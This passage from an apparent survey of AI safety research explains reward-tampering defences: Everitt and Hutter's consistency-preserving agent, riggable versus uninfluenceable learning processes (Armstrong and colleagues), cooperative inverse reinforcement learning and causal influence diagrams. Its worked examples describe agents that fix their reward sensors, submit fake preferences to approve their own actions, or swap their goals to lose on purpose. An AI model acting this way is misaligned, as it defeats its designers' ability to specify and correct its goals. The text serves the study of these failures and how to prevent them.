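In the chess example, the program considers u₁, which scores a lost game at −1, twice as likely as u₂, which scores it at 1. It can choose either position and any condition of its sensor. Three of its options are enough to show the effect of the ban:

| Action | Rewards predicted by B | Rewards predicted by C | Passes? | V(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, working sensor | 0 for certain | 0 for certain | yes | 0 |
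| Lose, working sensor | −1 (probability 2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 for certain | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | no | 1 |

Without the ban, the program picks the last row, which raises its expected posterior for u₂ to 1, three times the prior. With a working sensor, losing would lead it to believe in u₂ with probability 1/3 and in u₁ with probability 2/3, so its expected posterior for u₂ would still be 1/3. The ban removes the last row. The program then compares 0 with −1/3 and stays neutral, which is the better choice under u₁, the more probable function.

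Everitt and Hutter add that two altered sensors would also pass, one that always reports 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. By their definition, these sensors pass only in the neutral position, where the program still predicts a reward of 0. After a loss, a sensor fixed at 0 would report a reward that is impossible under either function, and a sensor that swaps the signs would report 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. The error doesn't affect the program's choice, because losing would be worth −1/3 with any sensor that passed.

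### Learning from a reward the agent could have faked

To justify substituting the observed reward for the inner reward, Everitt and Hutter also assume that the sensor will work unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The theorem shows that the agent has no incentive to tamper. If it therefore doesn't tamper, the observed reward equals the judge's score, and updating on the observed reward is the correct Bayesian update.

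Everitt and Hutter regard the assumption as natural, because anyone who trains a reinforcement learner already assumes that the agent receives the reward they send. Tampering also usually takes effort that the agent could spend on something else. But an agent that is indifferent to tampering may still do it by accident or as a side effect of another plan, and people may tamper with its sensor. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that their theorem rules out neither possibility.

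Everitt and Hutter also expect the agent to prefer a working sensor, because altering a signal can never make it more informative. But the one-step model can't support this expectation, because its reduced formula has no term for information. The agent makes no later decision in which it could use what it learns.

### Where the prior comes from

The theorem assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor works. To build an agent that meets this assumption, Everitt and Hutter suggest starting with the agent's predictions B, since most planning agents already have them, and working out a prior that matches them.

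Their method needs a few states in which the designers are sure that the sensor works. They might get these by running or simulating the agent under controlled conditions. In such a state the agent's predicted rewards reveal how much probability it implicitly gives to each group of utility functions. Suppose there are three candidates and two such states, which the candidates score as follows:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
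|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 1 |
| u₂ | 1 | 0 |
| u₃ | 0 | 0 |

If the agent predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 in state 1, then C(u₁) + C(u₂) = 0.7 and C(u₃) = 0.3. This prediction alone doesn't determine how the 0.7 is split between u₁ and u₂. If the agent also predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in state 2, then C(u₁) = 0.5, and so C(u₂) = 0.2.

In general, each state gives one equation for each possible reward:

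B(r | s) = Σ_u C(u) × C(r | s, u)

The priors C(u) are the unknowns. The designers need at least as many states as the number of utility functions divided by the number of reward levels, and more if the functions often agree. If no prior solves the equations exactly, they can take the one with the smallest total squared error. The agent can then use this prior in every other state, including states whose sensors nobody has checked.

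Everitt and Hutter also consider starting from a prior and building predictions to match it. This guarantees that the two agree. But it requires a model of how the signal is distorted, which they fear is too hard to specify, and designers who had such a model wouldn't need the ban.

### A test in a world of 20 states

Everitt and Hutter tested the agent in a small simulated world. Its 20 states combine five inner states with four sensor conditions. The sensor can work properly, reverse the sign of the reward, always report −3 or always report 3. Rewards are whole numbers from −3 to 3. The ten candidate utility functions are built from constants, straight lines and sine waves, and the simpler ones have higher priors. The agent acts by choosing which state to be in.

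An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The consistency-preserving agent first had to work out its prior from two states with working sensors. These gave it 14 equations for 10 unknowns, and it recovered the prior almost exactly. It then chose among the actions that passed the test, which in most versions of the experiment led only to states with working sensors.

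The program can also repeat the cycle of choosing, observing and updating, although the agent never plans more than one step ahead. In one run, the agent first chose a state with an expected value of about 0.96 under its prior, far below the reward of 3 it would have observed by tampering. It received a reward of 1 there, which ruled out all but one of the ten functions. It then moved to a state with a value of 2 under that function and stayed there.

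The experiment confirms that the algebra works and that the agent can learn from honest rewards. It gives little evidence about whether B and C would agree in practice. Everitt and Hutter built the agent's predictions from a prior over the same ten functions it later had to recover, so a matching prior was certain to exist. They also chose the two states carefully.

### Why not maximise the reduced formula directly?

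The ban reduces the value of an action to Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s). An agent that maximised this expression directly, without the test, would also have no reason to tamper in a single step. But if it acted repeatedly and C(u) never changed, it would never learn anything about values.

The designers could instead update the prior after each reward and have the agent maximise the formula with its current version. But the agent would repeat the mistake of the naive agent in Cake or Death, which judged its later actions by its present weights. In the chess example, suppose the program could ask the judge which function is right before choosing a position. With probability 2/3 it would hear u₁ and stay neutral, which is worth 0. With probability 1/3 it would hear u₂ and lose on purpose, which is worth −1/3 under its present weights. Asking is therefore worth 1/3 × (−1/3) = −1/9, while not asking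 is worth 0, so the program would avoid asking. Everitt and Hutter note that in the extreme case such an agent would modify itself to remove its ability to learn.

The consistency-preserving agent is designed to judge a state by the beliefs it will hold after the reward. If the program applied this rule to the same choice, it would value a deliberate loss at 1 in the case where u₂ is right. Asking would then be worth 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, so the program would ask. The reduced formula describes how this agent values actions that pass the test, but it is not the agent's goal. Everitt and Hutter consider the agent's willingness to learn by asking a major advantage. They argue for it from the design but don't prove it, because their model stops after one reward.

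### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that B and C agree in every state with a working sensor. Everitt and Hutter left open how to guarantee this outside small examples. They didn't know what would happen if no prior over the chosen utility functions matched the agent's predictions, or whether their method could handle infinitely many functions. They suggested that two very general priors, one over possible environments and one over possible utility functions, might agree closely enough.

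They also asked how much disagreement the result could tolerate. Their own program let the two probabilities for each reward differ by up to 0.01. Because V(a) equals the expected reward, we can calculate the effect of this difference in a single step. The absolute values of the seven rewards from −3 to 3 add up to 12, so V(a) for a permitted action can exceed its value under the reduced formula by at most 0.01 × 12 = 0.12. A small mismatch therefore leaves only a small incentive to tamper, at least when there are few reward levels and one decision.

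The agent must also have at least one action that passes the test. Everitt and Hutter assume this, although they think it plausible that designers could identify some safe actions, such as doing nothing. The test is strict because B and C must agree in every state that an action might lead to, however unlikely. Everitt and Hutter ask whether agreement on average would be enough.

The averaged test would preserve the reduced formula in a single step, since an action's expected reward would stay the same, but it would not protect the agent's beliefs from manipulation. Suppose an action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. One utility function assigns these states 1 and −1, the other assigns them −1 and 1, and each function has a prior of 1/2. The agent rigs the sensor to report 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2. Each reward still appears half the time on average, as the prior predicts,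 but the agent becomes certain of the first function whichever state it reaches. It gains nothing immediately, but an agent with further decisions to make could benefit from having fixed in advance which function it would believe.

The theorem also assumes that the given set of candidate utility functions includes the true one. A badly chosen set can bring back wireheading in another form. One possible candidate scores each state by what the sensor reports there, so it gives the maximum score to any state in which the sensor is stuck at its maximum. No reward can eliminate this candidate, because it agrees with every sensor reading, even after tampering. Everitt and Hutter point out that it might do no harm if its prior were low enough. For example, with a prior of 0.01 and rewards between −1 and 1, it could add at most 0.02 to the value of tampering.

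A cleaner remedy is to admit only utility functions that ignore the condition of the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent's value then depends only on the rest of the world. They also prove an approximate version for an agent with a single utility function. If changing the sensor alone can shift the function's score by at most ε, tampering with the sensor can shift the value of an action by at most ε. One way to construct such functions, they suggest, is to apply the same scoring rule to each small piece of the agent's representation of the world and add up the results. The sensor takes up only a few of the pieces, so it has little effect on the total. This works only if the representation is laid out roughly like the real world and people care roughly equally about all parts of that world. They leave open whether either condition is realistic, and whether such constructions are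 necessary.

Everitt and Hutter expected the method to also work for agents that learn from people's behaviour or advice. Here r stands for what a person does or recommends, and C(r | s, u) is the probability that someone with utility function u would do or recommend it. The first part of the proof still holds, because it uses only the fact that these probabilities add up to 1. The designers would have to supply the probabilities themselves, as a model of human choice.

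### Extending the test to a series of actions

The restriction to one action and one reward was the first item on the 2016 paper's list of open questions. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, gave a version for agents that act repeatedly. Each agent has a separate reward predictor, which learns from data that people supply and estimates how good a course of events is. The predictor may be more naive than the agent, for example by taking all of its data at face value.

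Everitt and Hutter give the example of a system that runs a city's services and learns from preferences residents submit through a website. The system discovers that it can submit preferences itself and soon approves all of its own actions.

To prevent this, the agent compares the probability the predictor currently gives each possible reward function with the probability it expects the predictor to give that function later. It may follow a policy only if the two are equal for every reward function. Suppose the predictor gives a certain reward function a probability of 0.5. The agent may collect honest feedback from residents if that feedback is equally likely to change the probability to 0.9 or 0.1, because the expected later probability is still 0.5. It may not submit fake preferences that are certain to raise the probability to 0.9.

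Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent restricted in this way has no direct incentive to corrupt its data. Their proof compares two policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities but send different data to the predictor. If the restriction allows both policies, the agent values them equally. The proof requires the expected later belief to equal the current one for each possible sequence of actions and observations, not just on average, as in the state-by-state requirement of the one-step test.

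The result doesn't cover an agent that favours a policy for other reasons and corrupts its data along the way. If the corrupted data then biased the predictor towards the same behaviour, the agent could get stuck repeating it. To avoid this, Everitt and Hutter rely on data about situations other than the agent's current one, so that the predictor can check one source against another.

The agent may also find that no policy passes. If it already knows that honest residents will convince the predictor, the predictor's expected later belief is 0.9 even without cheating, so the honest policy also fails. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected belief with the one expected under some default policy, instead of with the current belief. This helps, but the designers then have to choose a suitable default.

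If the agent and the predictor share the same beliefs, every policy passes the test, so the test is unnecessary. It is meant for systems built from separate parts, which are usually easier to construct. But each part must still reason by Bayes' rule, and the test adds complexity. Everitt and Hutter were unsure whether such a system would be easier to build than a single Bayesian agent, and left the question of how practical the designs are to later experiments.

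## Human values as a fact that no policy can change

Everitt and Hutter banned the actions that would let their agent bias its own evidence. Another approach is to design an agent that can't bias what it learns, because its actions can reveal the goal it is trying to learn but can't change it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define this property exactly and make the strongest formal case for it. They study an agent that has to pursue its goal while it is still learning what that goal is.

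A traveller who wants to know when a train leaves gains nothing by bribing the clerk to name a convenient time, because the bribe doesn't change when the train leaves. If human values were also a fact that a value learner's actions couldn't change, it would have no reason to corrupt its teachers to change its goal. Its designers would not need to detect tampering or decide which actions to ban.

### Three kinds of learning process

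A history is a sequence of actions and observations, and a complete history h covers everything the agent does and sees in a run of fixed length. A reward function R gives each complete history a score. It plays the same part as a value learner's candidate utility functions, except that it scores whole histories instead of states. A learning process, written ρ, gives the probability of each reward function once the history is complete:

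P(R | h, ρ)

This definition covers almost anything. "Adopt the goal your programmer names" and "adopt whatever goal you write on this sheet of paper" both count as learning processes. Armstrong and colleagues start with a broad definition so they can then say which processes deserve to be called learning.

The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

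The agent judges what happens by the values it would hold afterwards, as in Armstrong's earlier decision rule. Its policy therefore affects both what happens and which values the agent will use to judge it.

An environment μ specifies how the world responds to the agent, by giving the probability of each observation after any history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior over environments and updates it to P(μ | h) after seeing history h. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η, giving the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

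P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h)

The history appears on the right-hand side only in P(μ | h), which represents the agent's knowledge of its environment. The agent can improve that knowledge, but η fixes in advance which reward functions go with which environment.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, meaning that the agent's policy can't change its expected outcome. Because the agent's beliefs about the environment obey conservation of expected evidence,

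Σ_h P(h | π) × P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ)

and the policy π doesn't appear on the right. This is Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, extended to a whole series of actions. The 2020 definition asks for slightly less. It takes the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and requires only that the policy can't change this average.

Earlier writings called rigging "bias", but *Reward function learning* (2018) replaced the term because it already had too many other meanings. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an older online post, connects rigging and influence to the Cake or Death problem. An agent rigs the learning process when it foresees the programmer's answer and avoids hearing it. It influences the process without rigging it when it avoids hearing "the moral value is the hard one", because avoiding that statement shifts no probability on average.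 An uninfluenceable process prevents both, because it stays unriggable whatever background facts the agent knows.

### Banker or doctor?

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks either their mother or their father which career to pursue. Each parent will answer "banker" or "doctor", and the child adopts the career named by the parent they asked. Success is easier for a banker, so the banker function R_B gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function R_D gives a reward of 1.

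There are four possible environments, which differ in what each parent would say if asked. The child's rule never changes, but its classification depends on the child's prior over these environments:

| What the child believes | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on which career | half R_B, half R_D | half R_B, half R_D | uninfluenceable |
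| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | half R_B, half R_D | half R_B, half R_D | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is a fact about the child's world. The rule η assigns R_B to the world where both say "banker" and R_D to the world where both say "doctor". The child can find out which world it is in by asking either parent.

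If all four combinations are equally likely, the child still can't shift the average outcome by choosing whom to ask, but no rule η fits. One of the four is the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and she says "banker", the child becomes certain of R_B while still giving this world a probability of 1/2, so η must assign R_B to it. By the same reasoning, the father's answer of "doctor" means η must assign R_D to it, and η can't do both. In this world the child's choice of parent determines the career, though the child doesn't know in advance which career each choice leads to.

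If the child knows how the parents disagree, it can choose which parent to ask. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is not really learning.

An unriggable process can become riggable when the agent learns something. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely at first, and the child then learns that the mother would say "doctor". Asking her is now worth 1, while asking the father is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the child avoids asking her. *Reward function learning* gives another example, a household robot that can ask either an adult or an infant who answers at random. If the robot knows nothing about either answer and adopts the first one it hears, its learning process is unriggable, but it has no reason to prefer the adult. The learning process "ask the adult" is uninfluenceable,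 because the adult's wish is part of the robot's environment whether or not the robot asks.

### How an unriggable process can still go wrong

Suppose a coin flip decides which side an agent will play in a game of chess. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its reward function gives 1 if white doesn't win. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

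Each reward function has a probability of 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent earns its reward by making its own side lose, and losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent can win half the games it tries to win and lose every game it tries to lose, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1. The agent therefore swaps the reward functions and, in every game, pursues the opposite of what its designers intended.

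The manipulation leaves the average unchanged because the agent reverses both outcomes at once. The swap moves the probability that white should win from 1 to 0 when the coin lands heads, and from 0 to 1 when it lands tails. A rule η that depended only on how the coin would land would have to give both answers for each result, so the process is influenceable.

### Theorem 4 and its odd mixtures

Although the chess agent manipulates its goal, unriggability and uninfluenceability are mathematically close. Armstrong and colleagues show in Theorem 4 that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every complete history. The counterpart may need a larger set of environments and a new prior, but the agent's predictions about what it will observe stay the same. An agent's value formula depends only on the average reward function, so both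 processes lead to the same best behaviour.

The equivalence can require strange reward functions. For the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, the proof's construction gives the following rule:

| Mother's and father's answers | Reward function assigned by the new rule |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D |
| Both "doctor" | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B |
| One of each | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D |

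If the mother says "banker", either the father agrees or he doesn't, with even odds. The average of the two possible functions is

1/2 × (3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + 1/2 × (1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B

which is what the child would have adopted under the original process. The other three answers work in the same way. But in the world where both parents say "banker", the supposedly correct function gives one and a half times the usual credit for success as a banker and subtracts half the usual credit for success as a doctor. Neither parent asked for that.

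The construction is possible because there are usually far more environments than histories, which leaves a lot of freedom in assigning functions to environments. For example, with two possible actions, two possible observations and two turns, there are 16 complete histories but 64 deterministic environments, since each environment specifies one observation for each of the two opening actions and each of the four pairs of actions.

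Many of these extra environments are implausible. For the chess coin, the construction includes a world where the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the reward functions alone and tails if it swaps them. The agent's predictions don't change, because heads still has a probability of 1/2 after either action. The agent that loses on purpose then counts as having learned a fact about the coin. Theorem 4 therefore doesn't make any unriggable process safer. A designer who wants protection from such manipulation needs an η that assigns sensible reward functions to the environments the agent might really be in.

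### Giving up reward under every candidate

Riggable processes lead to a more basic failure. Suppose asking the mother now costs the child 1 unit of reward, whichever career turns out to be right:

| | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Function the child adopts | Value to the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

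Asking the father is better by 1 under both reward functions. But the child asks the mother, because that will earn it 9 under the banker function, while asking the father will earn it only 1 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means following one policy when another is guaranteed to score higher under every reward function the process might settle on.

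They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. For example, if all four combinations of answers are equally likely, asking the mother is worth (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 and asking the father is worth (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, so the child asks the father. The child's choice of parent can't make the easier function more likely, so the two options differ only by the penalty for asking the mother.

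By Theorem 7, which extends this result, a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. It must preserve mixtures, so an equal mixture of two functions becomes an equal mixture of their replacements.

The theorem doesn't imply that every riggable agent will sacrifice reward. If success as a doctor were also worth 10, the child would get 9 by asking the mother and 10 by asking the father, so it would sensibly ask the father. The process would still be riggable, but the child would have no easier career to steer towards. In practice, the damage depends on how much the candidate goals differ in difficulty, which designers may not know in advance.

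*Reward function learning* describes another symptom, in a robot that can set its own task by pushing a lever to "cook" or "wash". The robot's best plan is to cook two pizzas, then walk to the lever and set its task to cooking. The walk only justifies the cooking it has already done. Because a later choice can change the value of an earlier one, the robot has to judge each action by the whole run, which rules out standard algorithms that learn step by step. An agent with an unriggable process can use those algorithms and has no reason to justify its past actions.

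### What the agent would have learned

Most ways of learning from people are riggable, because what people say depends on what the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues offer a general fix, which they illustrate with an envelope. Suppose someone tells a new agent to maximise the reward function that a person wrote in an envelope an hour ago. If the agent follows the instruction properly, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because nothing it does can change the past. If the instruction instead refers to the function that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the process is riggable, because the agent can write that function itself.

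The fix is to refer to the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is not evidence of what someone else would have written if the agent had stayed off.

The same idea works for any learning process ρ. The designers choose a default policy π, and for each environment they define the right reward functions as those the original process would have settled on if the agent had followed π there:

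P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy but not on what the agent does, so the new process is uninfluenceable. For the child, the default might be "ask the mother". The right career is then whatever the mother would say, even if the child never asks her, and the father's answer matters only as evidence about hers. If the parents agree 80 percent of the time and each career is equally likely, hearing "banker" from the father gives R_B a probability of 0.8. If their answers are unrelated, the probability stays at 0.5.

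This removes the reason to steer, but the result depends heavily on the default. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", then banking is right when the default is to ask the mother and medicine is right when it is to ask the father, and the construction accepts either default. In a discussion below *Reward function learning*, its author suggests using the policy of an agent that only learns and never tries to maximise anything, but admits that defining such an agent is then the challenge. The agent must also be able to work out what people would have said in circumstances that never occurred.

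Armstrong and colleagues also give a purely algebraic way to make a process unriggable. After each action, they add a correction to the reward function to keep its expected value the same as under the default policy. Suppose the default action always leads to R, while another action leads to R or R′ with equal probability. The average after the other action would be 1/2 R + 1/2 R′, so the correction is 1/2 R − 1/2 R′. With the correction, an observation that pointed to R gives 3/2 R − 1/2 R′, and one that pointed to R′ gives 1/2 R + 1/2 R′. The average is now R, as under the default, but the agent may pursue a mixture that nobody proposed. The counterfactual repair avoids this because it assigns probabilities only to reward functions that the original process could have produced.

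### The child in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulated four-by-three grid. Money lies directly north of the agent's starting square, and a stethoscope lies directly south. The father is one square to the west and the mother is two squares to the east. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, and reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under R_D. Reaching either one ends the run, and every turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The agent adopts the career named by the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it gives the two careers equal weight.

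They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent whose default policy is to walk east to the mother, so the right career for that agent is the one the mother would name. Both agents used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. Each version was run 1,000 times. The table gives the value of the policies the agents converged on. "True value" is the standard agent's score when judged by the career the mother would name.

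| What the agent believes | Standard agent's plan | Its value by its own estimate | Its true value | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
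| The parents agree, even odds | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes straight north and gets 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent also knows what she will say, but its rule gives no weight to an answer it hasn't heard. It spends five turns visiting her and coming back, and gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The standard agent is sacrificing reward with certainty, because going straight to the money is better under both reward functions.

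When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. As long as it doesn't ask, it gives banking a weight of 1/2, so it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 from collecting the money. It collects the money, but under the doctor function it gets only −0.1, the penalty for one turn. The counterfactual agent walks south to the stethoscope and gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent has no reason to prefer one parent's answer, so it asks the father because he is closer. Visiting him takes three turns, and the agent expects an average reward of (9.7 + 0.7)/2 = 5.2. The counterfactual agent makes the five-turn trip to the mother, for an average of (9.5 + 0.5)/2 = 5.0. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the standard agent pursues the wrong career and gets −0.3. Its true average is (5.2 − 0.3)/2 = 2.45. The standard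 agent loses more than half of the reward it expected, even though the learning process in this case is unriggable.

The counterfactual agent does better partly by definition, because the experimenters made the mother's answer the standard of success and built it into that agent's default policy. They also told the agents exactly what each parent might say. The results illustrate how each kind of process behaves but don't test whether designers could choose a good default or whether an agent could reliably infer what a real person would have said.

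### A game in which only the human knows the goal

The best-known design that treats human values as a fixed but hidden fact appeared four years earlier, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes a game between a human and a robot who share one reward function. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function by watching what they do. The paper points out that a robot shouldn't adopt that function as its own, because a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning would end up wanting coffee. In the cooperative version, the robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward.

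At the start of the game, the starting state and a parameter θ, which determines the reward function, are drawn at random. Both players know the probabilities, so they share a prior over reward functions, but only the human sees θ. On each turn both players observe the state, act, and see each other's actions. Both receive the reward that θ specifies. Since θ never changes during the game, it is part of the environment in the sense Armstrong and colleagues use. The rule η assigns to each environment the reward function its θ specifies, so the robot's learning is uninfluenceable by construction.

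Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's choices depend only on the current state and its beliefs about θ, and the human's choices depend only on those and θ itself. In one of their examples, the players make paperclips worth θ each and staples worth 1 − θ each, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

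Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Making 90 staples is then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for a mixed batch and 15 for 90 paperclips. If the robot ignored the human's choice, its best option would be the mixed batch, worth 50.

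The game also gives the human a reason to teach. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A human who thought only of her own turn would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects people to act this way would infer only that θ is below 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. When the players choose their policies together, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

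A simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions gave a similar result. A program that chose demonstrations for their teaching value helped the robot more than one that collected as much reward as it could. The robot did best when it assumed its teacher's skill was somewhere between random and perfect. It learned nothing if it assumed the teacher acted at random. If it assumed the teacher acted perfectly, it couldn't tell apart the many reward functions that would produce the same path.

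Solving these games takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces it exponentially by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. The method also works without assuming that the human is rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human still taught and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching.

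### Does the game prevent rigging?

*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020) quotes and answers Rohin Shah's argument that a robot playing such a game as well as possible cannot rig its learning. Shah argues that the true reward function is fixed from the start, so the robot's expected beliefs about it can't depend on its plans. He contrasts this with a system made of two parts, an estimator that infers the reward function by a set rule and a controller that chooses actions. If the controller has information the estimator lacks, it can arrange evidence that leads the estimator to infer an easy goal. Everitt and Hutter's separate reward predictor could be misled in the same way, so they restricted the agent's policies. A single agent that maximises expected reward under its prior has no less-informed part to mislead.

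*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* replies that a prior over reward functions is useless without a model of human choice, which links what people want to what they do. If someone keeps ordering Sichuan hot pot at the same restaurant and recommends it to friends, they probably like it. But if they owe money to the owner, who is a mobster, the same behaviour is much weaker evidence that they like the food. The game's two-player structure doesn't supply this model of choice. An agent with the wrong model could apply probability theory correctly and still conclude that people want a drug it has forced on them.

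Shah largely agreed. He had claimed only that an optimal policy wouldn't rig the learning relative to the game's own prior, and he accepted that a bad prior or a bad rule for updating it would still cause problems. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a prior. The agent in Cake or Death seems to have a prior and a way to update it, but if "correct" just means whatever the programmer ends up saying, the agent can rig the learning by changing what the programmer says. A prior protects against this only if it is about something the agent can't influence. In a comment below *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, its author judged the cooperative game to be free of bias in principle but not in practice.

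Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the best pair of policies as what the players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ. They call it "clearly infeasible" to program both players to follow such a plan, since one of them is a person. They leave for later work the problem of how two independent players would come to understand each other's signals.

### What designers must settle in advance

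An uninfluenceable process guarantees that the agent is learning about something it can't change, but not that this is the right thing to learn. *Reward function learning* lists several uninfluenceable processes that would be useless or worse. One never learns anything, another does the opposite of what the adult wants, and a third follows the wishes of the infant. A fixed rule that rewards smiling faces would also be uninfluenceable, but it would give the agent the same reason to alter people that Hibbard found in his own early proposal. The definition of η doesn't specify which rule designers should choose.

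The choice also has to be right from the start. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the modifications. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore work out a great deal rigorously in advance and give up some of their ability to correct mistakes later.

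Designers must also define what the process refers to. A rule such as "the career the mother would name if asked" seems clear to a person, but an agent needs definitions of "asking" and "mother" that still apply in situations its designers never considered. In the grid, entering a particular square counts as asking. Outside it, an agent might satisfy a loose definition by asking a recording, or by asking a sleeping parent and counting a mumble as an answer. Armstrong and colleagues regard this as an instance of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to refer to things in the world, and don't try to solve it.

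Because of these drawbacks, designers might reasonably settle for less than the ideal. *Reward function learning* concedes that almost any process that relies on human feedback can be rigged to some degree, and suggests that a little rigging might be acceptable in exchange for other advantages if designers could measure and limit it. Armstrong and colleagues likewise ask whether some processes might be "almost unriggable" while being easier to specify and to change during use. They give no measure of how close to unriggable a process would have to be, and Theorem 7 helps little because it classifies processes only as riggable or unriggable, not by degree.

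## Removing the incentive to tamper instead of banning the act

Everitt and Hutter's chess program would gain by rigging its sensor, and only the ban stops it. Other designs try to make tampering worthless to the agent, so no ban is needed. Everitt and colleagues identify which designs achieve this and under what assumptions. They expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences, such as isolating or encrypting the reward process, so they look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper, however capable it becomes.

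### Finding motives in a diagram

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward. To find such goals, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect the agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables. An arrow usually means that the first variable can affect the second, but an arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the first variable's value when it decides.

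Influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if a directed path leads from one of the agent's decisions through X to a reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner has at least two kinds of path:

action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function in use → reward

Designers want the agent to earn reward only by doing its intended task, not by altering its reward function. If they can remove the causal path from the agent's actions to reward through the reward function, the agent has no motive to tamper with it. When the agent learns, if every causal path from a variable X to reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to make X more informative.

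A missing path proves that the agent has no motive to tamper, provided the designers' diagram includes every causal influence that exists in reality. A motive may be absent even when there is a path. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward has nothing to gain by changing it.

Everitt and colleagues analyse tampering with the reward function separately from tampering with its inputs, because a design can remove the incentive for one but not the other.

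### Scoring plans by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one remedy in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent simulates possible futures and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. If Θ_t is the reward function in use at time t and S_t is the state of the world, an ordinary learner planning at time k maximises the first of these sums, and Schmidhuber's agent maximises the second:

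Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t)

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k)

In the rocks-and-diamonds world, where the code at first wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, an ordinary learner sets the reward for both to +1. An agent that uses the current reward function gains nothing from this change, because it would still score each diamond at −1.

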